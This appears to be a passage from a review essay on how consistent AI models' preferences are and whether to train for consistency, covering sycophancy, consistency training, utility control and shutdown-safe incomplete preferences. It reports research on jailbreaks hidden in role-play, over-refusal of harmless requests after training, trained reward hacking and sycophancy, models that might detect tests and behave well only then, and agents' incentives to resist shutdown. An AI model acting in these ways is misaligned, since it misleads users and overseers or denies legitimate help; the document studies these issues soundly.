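Some researchers use "incoherence" for a different property. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to make the same mistake each time or different ones. They divided a model's error into two parts:

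error = bias² + variance

The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Variance measures how scattered a model's answers are, so a model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias and scores 0.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which gives an error-incoherence of 25%. If a larger model has 0.05 for both, its variance is half as large, but its error-incoherence is 50%.

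The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy exam questions. It tended to rise with size on the hardest questions, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

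Longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence in every setting. The fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to a single question by length of reasoning, the longer ones were less consistent in their errors, though about equally accurate. The finding that reasoning helped on the ladders is compatible with this result, since it concerns whether a model is allowed to reason, rather than how long it reasons on a given attempt. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

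The measure can't detect a preference cycle, because a model that always repeats the same cycle has no variance. Calculating the bias in a choice between grants also requires first deciding which grant is correct. The study is more relevant to reversals, since it suggests that better models may still vary a great deal on the questions they find hardest. In one example that comes close to a value judgment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it gave a different response in nearly every sample.

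### Orderly preferences that did not motivate better work

A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: saving lives of different nationalities, of different religions, and of different animal species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, with a range across models of only 93.4% to 95.6%. The small Qwen3.5 9B was within two points of the best model, so the accuracy of these predictions no longer separates weaker models from stronger ones very well.

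The researchers then offered outcomes from each model's own ranking as prizes. They asked the model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a Chinese text. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing the prize.

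Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work done under a direct instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work done from the same prompt without it. The prize also had some effect, since work done when the money would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated prize.

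One explanation is that models learn in training to do their best on ordinary requests, whatever the user plans to do with the result. A model might rank the clinic above the library and still write an equally good application for each, as most donors would want. The models may also have doubted that the prize was real, although harmful prizes in the same kind of prompt did affect their work.

The models in this experiment did choose consistently when asked, so it doesn't show that their preferences were illusory. Mazeika and colleagues also found that preferences had some influence outside the forced-choice format. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cast doubt on the further assumption that a model will put more effort into whatever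 it ranks higher. Evidence that rankings have become more coherent therefore doesn't by itself show that models pursue what they rank higher.

### Stability over a conversation

None of these studies measured whether a model keeps its preferences while it talks to someone. Mazeika and colleagues came closest by asking their questions after long records of software work. They tracked seven outcomes at ten points in such a record, and GPT-4o mini's utilities barely changed. This shows that irrelevant text had little effect on the model's ranking. But a discussion of program code contains no arguments about the outcomes and no user who hopes for a particular answer, so the test was much less demanding than the donor's conversation.

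Models that are more coherent in fresh contexts are not necessarily more stable under pressure. In Huang and Zhang's experiment with moral stories, a user's opinion swayed the newer Claude Sonnet 5 far more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model could rank every grant transitively at the start of a conversation, adopt the donor's view at turn 4, and give another transitive ranking at turn 7. It would pass a test for cycles both times, even if the second ranking reversed the first.

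## Whether models should be trained to be coherent

Developers don't have to wait and see whether coherence grows with capability, because they can train for it. What they get will depend on what they reward. A developer might want a model to:

- give the same answer when only irrelevant wording changes
- keep its answer under pressure that contains no reasons
- make transitive choices
- apply one fixed ranking of values in every conversation

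A model can give the same answer when a question is reworded but change it under pressure. Suppose a donor asks a model to choose between a clinic and a library. The model picks the clinic however the donor words the question, but switches when the donor says "I was hoping you'd say the library." Another model might keep its answers under both rewording and pressure and still have a preference cycle, always picking the clinic over the library, the library over the park, and the park over the clinic.

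A model with no cycles might still rank the clinic first for a donor who cares most about health, and the library first for a donor whose charity exists to promote reading. Such a model has no fixed ranking of values, and most donors would be glad of that. Meeting all four targets wouldn't guarantee good advice, because a model could meet them by always ranking grants in alphabetical order.

### Reasons to train for consistency

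Developers usually reward a model for one answer at a time, so training doesn't penalise two answers that look fine separately but conflict. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring related answers together. A consistency function φ is 0 when a group of answers fits together and −1 when it doesn't. The developer then trains the model to maximise

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

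where θ stands for the model's parameters, L measures the quality of individual answers, the x's are questions, the y's are the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. To train for transitivity, φ could be −1 whenever the answers about three pairs form a cycle.

Training with that penalty might create a preference where there was none. A model that has no preference among the three grants and picks at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.25 on average. It could avoid the penalty by adopting any firm ranking. The term L is supposed to prevent this, but it can't if the people rating individual answers can't tell which grant is better.

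Training for consistency could still bring several benefits, including predictability. If wording doesn't change a model's answers, a donor who tries one version of a question learns how the model will answer the others, and so does a researcher who measures the model's values with a single prompt. But a model can be predictably wrong, and a donor who sees the same recommendation ten times may trust it too much.

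Another reason to train models to be coherent is that auditors might then learn about a model by asking it. Pres and colleagues want models' descriptions of their own behaviour to match what they do, so that a model that claims to put saving lives first picks the grant that saves more lives. They concede that such a match wouldn't guarantee honesty. They also discuss a worry that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise tests and behave well only during them. They reply that deception gets harder to sustain as the number of checks grows, which is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

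Training a model to be coherent could also make it harder to exploit. Transitive choices would block simple money pumps, and stable answers across wordings would block those that use two different prompts. A shared record of trades would block both kinds without retraining, but neither the training nor the record would protect a model from a broker who lies.

Equal treatment is a better reason. Suppose two donors ask the same question about the same three grants, and their earlier messages suggest different social backgrounds. If b and b′ are those backgrounds and q is the question, Pres and colleagues want

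P(answer | b, q) ≈ P(answer | b′, q)

whenever the background has no bearing on the task. Nobody has to settle whether health matters more than reading to see that the donors should get the same advice. Someone does have to decide what is irrelevant. A donor's accent is, but the fact that the donor lives an hour from the nearest hospital may not be. This is the problem of individuation again, and a developer who gets it wrong will train the model to ignore something that matters.

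### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to answer alike with and without a misleading cue. For sycophancy, the main method had three steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question with no cue (the clean prompt) and save its answer.
2. Add a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" This makes the wrapped prompt.
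3. Train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it gave to the clean one.

This is bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT. The model supplies its own target answers, so nobody has to write them or update them when the developer's guidelines change. A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal activity instead of its words. It minimises the average of

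‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activity of the model in training at a given layer and token, and h₀ is that of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

The table shows how often three of the models avoided the wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
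| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both methods helped the smaller models considerably. Gemini had less room to improve, and its gain from ACT is small enough to be due to chance. BCT lowered Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions by about one percentage point.

Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside role-play or other distracting text. On one set of attacks, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this.

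In the sycophancy test, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that ignored users' opinions altogether would have done very well. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether the training makes models do this. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods, then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a hint that named either the correct answer or another wrong one.

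Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints more than half the time, and after training they followed both far less often. Depending on the method, the drop for correct hints was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight but not to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

This only partly supports the objection that consistency training suppresses justified changes of mind. "I believe the answer is B" contains no argument, so a model that ignores it is disregarding only the user's opinion, which may deserve some weight. The experiment didn't include messages that give new facts, such as news that the clinic's nurse has resigned. But Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting useful persuasion.

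One reply is that developers can train for both. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of this, using training targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, and it mostly weakened the whole effect. But their hints gave a model little evidence beyond what it already knew. Pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the donor reports the nurse's resignation or says "I'd prefer the library" would at least contain the distinction the model is supposed to learn.

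The position of the hint also mattered. Every hint in training came before the question. When a wrong hint came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and one of the other methods removed less than a tenth of its influence. Donors usually push back after the model has answered, so a model trained only on hints that come before the question might still give way at turn 4.

### Copying a model's faults

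BCT and ACT reproduce whatever the model does on clean prompts, whether good or bad. Irpan and colleagues warn that this can make a model consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they kept only the requests that the model had refused without the distracting text.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into open-weight models and then applied seven kinds of consistency training to see how it affects models that are already faulty. To produce sycophancy, for instance, they used exchanges in which a user proposes the correct answer to a maths problem and the model confirms it. The resulting models also tended to confirm wrong answers. The table gives the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, after the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

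| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy rose on average under both methods. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs with ACT and in 7 of 20 with BCT. The BCT result is compatible with chance, as are both methods' results for misleading patterns. The five other methods, which train a model on answers it has generated and usually selected or revised, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

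Africa and Mani suggest that the results differ because one fault is more stable than the other. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, so training for agreement tended to remove the cheating. The sycophantic models kept to one pattern of validation and praise, which such training reinforces. If that is right, the training is more likely to entrench a stable bad value than an erratic one.

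These results are compatible with the gains in Gemma and Gemini. Ordinary models are usually not sycophantic on clean prompts, so they have good answers to copy, whereas Africa and Mani's models had already learned to be sycophantic. The starting point also mattered among their Llama models, where consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions without instruction training and left it almost unchanged in versions with it. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before training for consistency, then testing the model again.

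That advice is easier to follow in mathematics than in ethics. A developer can check whether a model has confirmed a wrong sum and leave that example out. If the model prefers the park to the clinic on a clean prompt, the developer has no comparable way to check whether the preference is worth copying.

### Rewarding better moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model to argue well about moral questions, hoping it would also judge them well. They didn't train for consistency directly. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties in each one. Google's Gemma 4 4B then wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism.

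The same model judged the arguments, comparing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted a pair as a tie if the model's choice depended on the order. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. After the model had trained on the dilemmas twice, the researchers tested it on other moral questions.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
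| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and gave less space to reservations. But it was about as sycophantic as before, accepted users' framing slightly more often and understood fables slightly less well. A developer who measured only the effect of order would have missed these shortcomings and judged the training a clear success.

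Even that improvement was limited to one role. When the trained model judged arguments written by people, swapping the order of the arguments changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also made verdicts steadier, without any training. With suitable examples, order effects fell to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model now accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

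A defender of consistency training could object that this experiment rewarded persuasive argument, so its failure to improve judgment is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding consistency. The model was also small, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Both points are fair. A verdict that depends on the order of the options is also a fault in any model. Even so, the results give developers a reason to measure consistency and judgment separately. A model that firmly recommends the clinic to the donor in either order may still have accepted a mistaken assumption in the question.

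### Replacing a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a model's preferences, an approach they call utility control. They used it to bring the model's choices closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly, a group meant to represent the public.

For each question about two outcomes, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and assigned each one a political party. Llama 3.3 70B played the six citizens and cast their votes. The researchers then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to match the result. If p is the share of citizens who voted for the first outcome, the training minimised

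−p log P(first) − (1 − p) log P(second)

where P is the model's probability of giving each answer. A second term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been. On questions held back from training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it named the outcome with its own highest utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before.

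This shows that developers can shift a model's preferences across a wide range of outcomes, but not that the new preferences are more coherent, and the method doesn't aim for that. The formula's value is lowest when the model's probability of picking an option equals that option's share of the vote. If the assembly favours the clinic over the library by four votes to two, a perfectly trained model will pick the clinic two-thirds of the time, so reversals between conversations will still be common.

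If two citizens hold each of Condorcet's three rankings, their majority votes will form a cycle, and training on those votes will teach the model the same cycle. Six voters are also too few to reliably reflect the wider public. If 60% of all possible citizens favoured the clinic, a random panel of six would still give the library a majority 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time.

One objection to any fixed ranking, whoever chooses it, is that it erases reasonable disagreement. People who agree on all the facts can still differ over whether a village needs a clinic more than a library. A model that gave every donor the assembly's answer would push them all toward one view, and a popular chatbot would do this on a very large scale.

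Pres and colleagues reply that a developer can train a model to be consistent without making it answer everyone the same way. The model can give similar answers to users who state the same priorities and different answers to users whose priorities conflict. They add that the priorities should come from the users, and that the model shouldn't guess them from protected characteristics such as race. This answers the objection to training for consistency in general, but it doesn't justify using a single ranking for everyone. It also leaves open what the model should tell a donor who hasn't stated any priorities and wants advice on choosing them.

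### Leaving gaps on purpose

Thornley's proposal for safer AI systems departs from full coherence in a different way, by leaving some of an agent's preferences incomplete so that the agent has no reason to resist being shut down.

Suppose an agent manages grants for the donor, who may switch it off on Friday or let it run until Sunday. If its preferences are complete, it prefers the Friday outcome, prefers the Sunday outcome or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, a slightly better grant on Sunday would give it a reason to keep itself running. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between the two outcomes, and can still have none after the Sunday grant improves slightly.

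Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between outcomes with the same shutdown time. If shutdown comes on Friday, the agent prefers having funded the clinic to having funded the park, and the same is true if it comes on Sunday. It has no preference between making one grant before a Friday shutdown and making three before a Sunday shutdown. It should then do useful work for as long as it runs, without giving anything up to change when it is shut down.

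To train this, developers would give the agent the same situation many times and reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time. The agent would get the most reward by choosing the time at random and pursuing its goal well whichever time it chose. The training would therefore reward reversals about when to shut down but discourage reversals about how to use the time before then.

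Wentworth and Lorell raise the main objection, which is that the gaps may not last because the agent would have an incentive to fill them in or its training would tend to do so. Thornley's rule about options the agent has turned down shows that the gaps needn't leave the agent worse off, but not that they would survive later training for another purpose, especially training that rewards the agent for finishing long tasks.

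Forced-choice training could be a problem for the same reason. If developers always make a model pick A or B and reward firm answers, they leave no room for a preference gap. Training against cycles is easier to reconcile with Thornley's proposal, since an agent can lack a preference between Friday and Sunday without having cyclic preferences. Developers who want this protection should therefore treat completeness and transitivity as separate goals.

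### What developers ask of their models

The version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026 says that Claude may adapt its tone to the setting but should keep the same underlying values, and should resist attempts to destabilise them through role-play or persistent pressure. It also says that Claude should treat moral questions without dogmatism, remain uncertain where that is warranted, and revise principles and intuitions in light of each other. The exceptions are a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, which Claude should keep to even when it meets an argument against them that seems compelling.

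The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, take a similar position on sycophancy. They say a model shouldn't change its position solely to agree with the user, and the facts in its answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on the user's phrasing.

These passages are about irrelevant wording and pressure without reasons. They don't require a model to rank every pair of grants, or to give every donor the same ranking. Under either policy, the model should still recommend the clinic after the donor says "I was hoping you'd say the library", and should reconsider when the donor reports that the nurse has resigned. Training that rewards only unchanged answers would teach the model to keep its recommendation under pressure, but might make it less likely to reconsider when the facts change.
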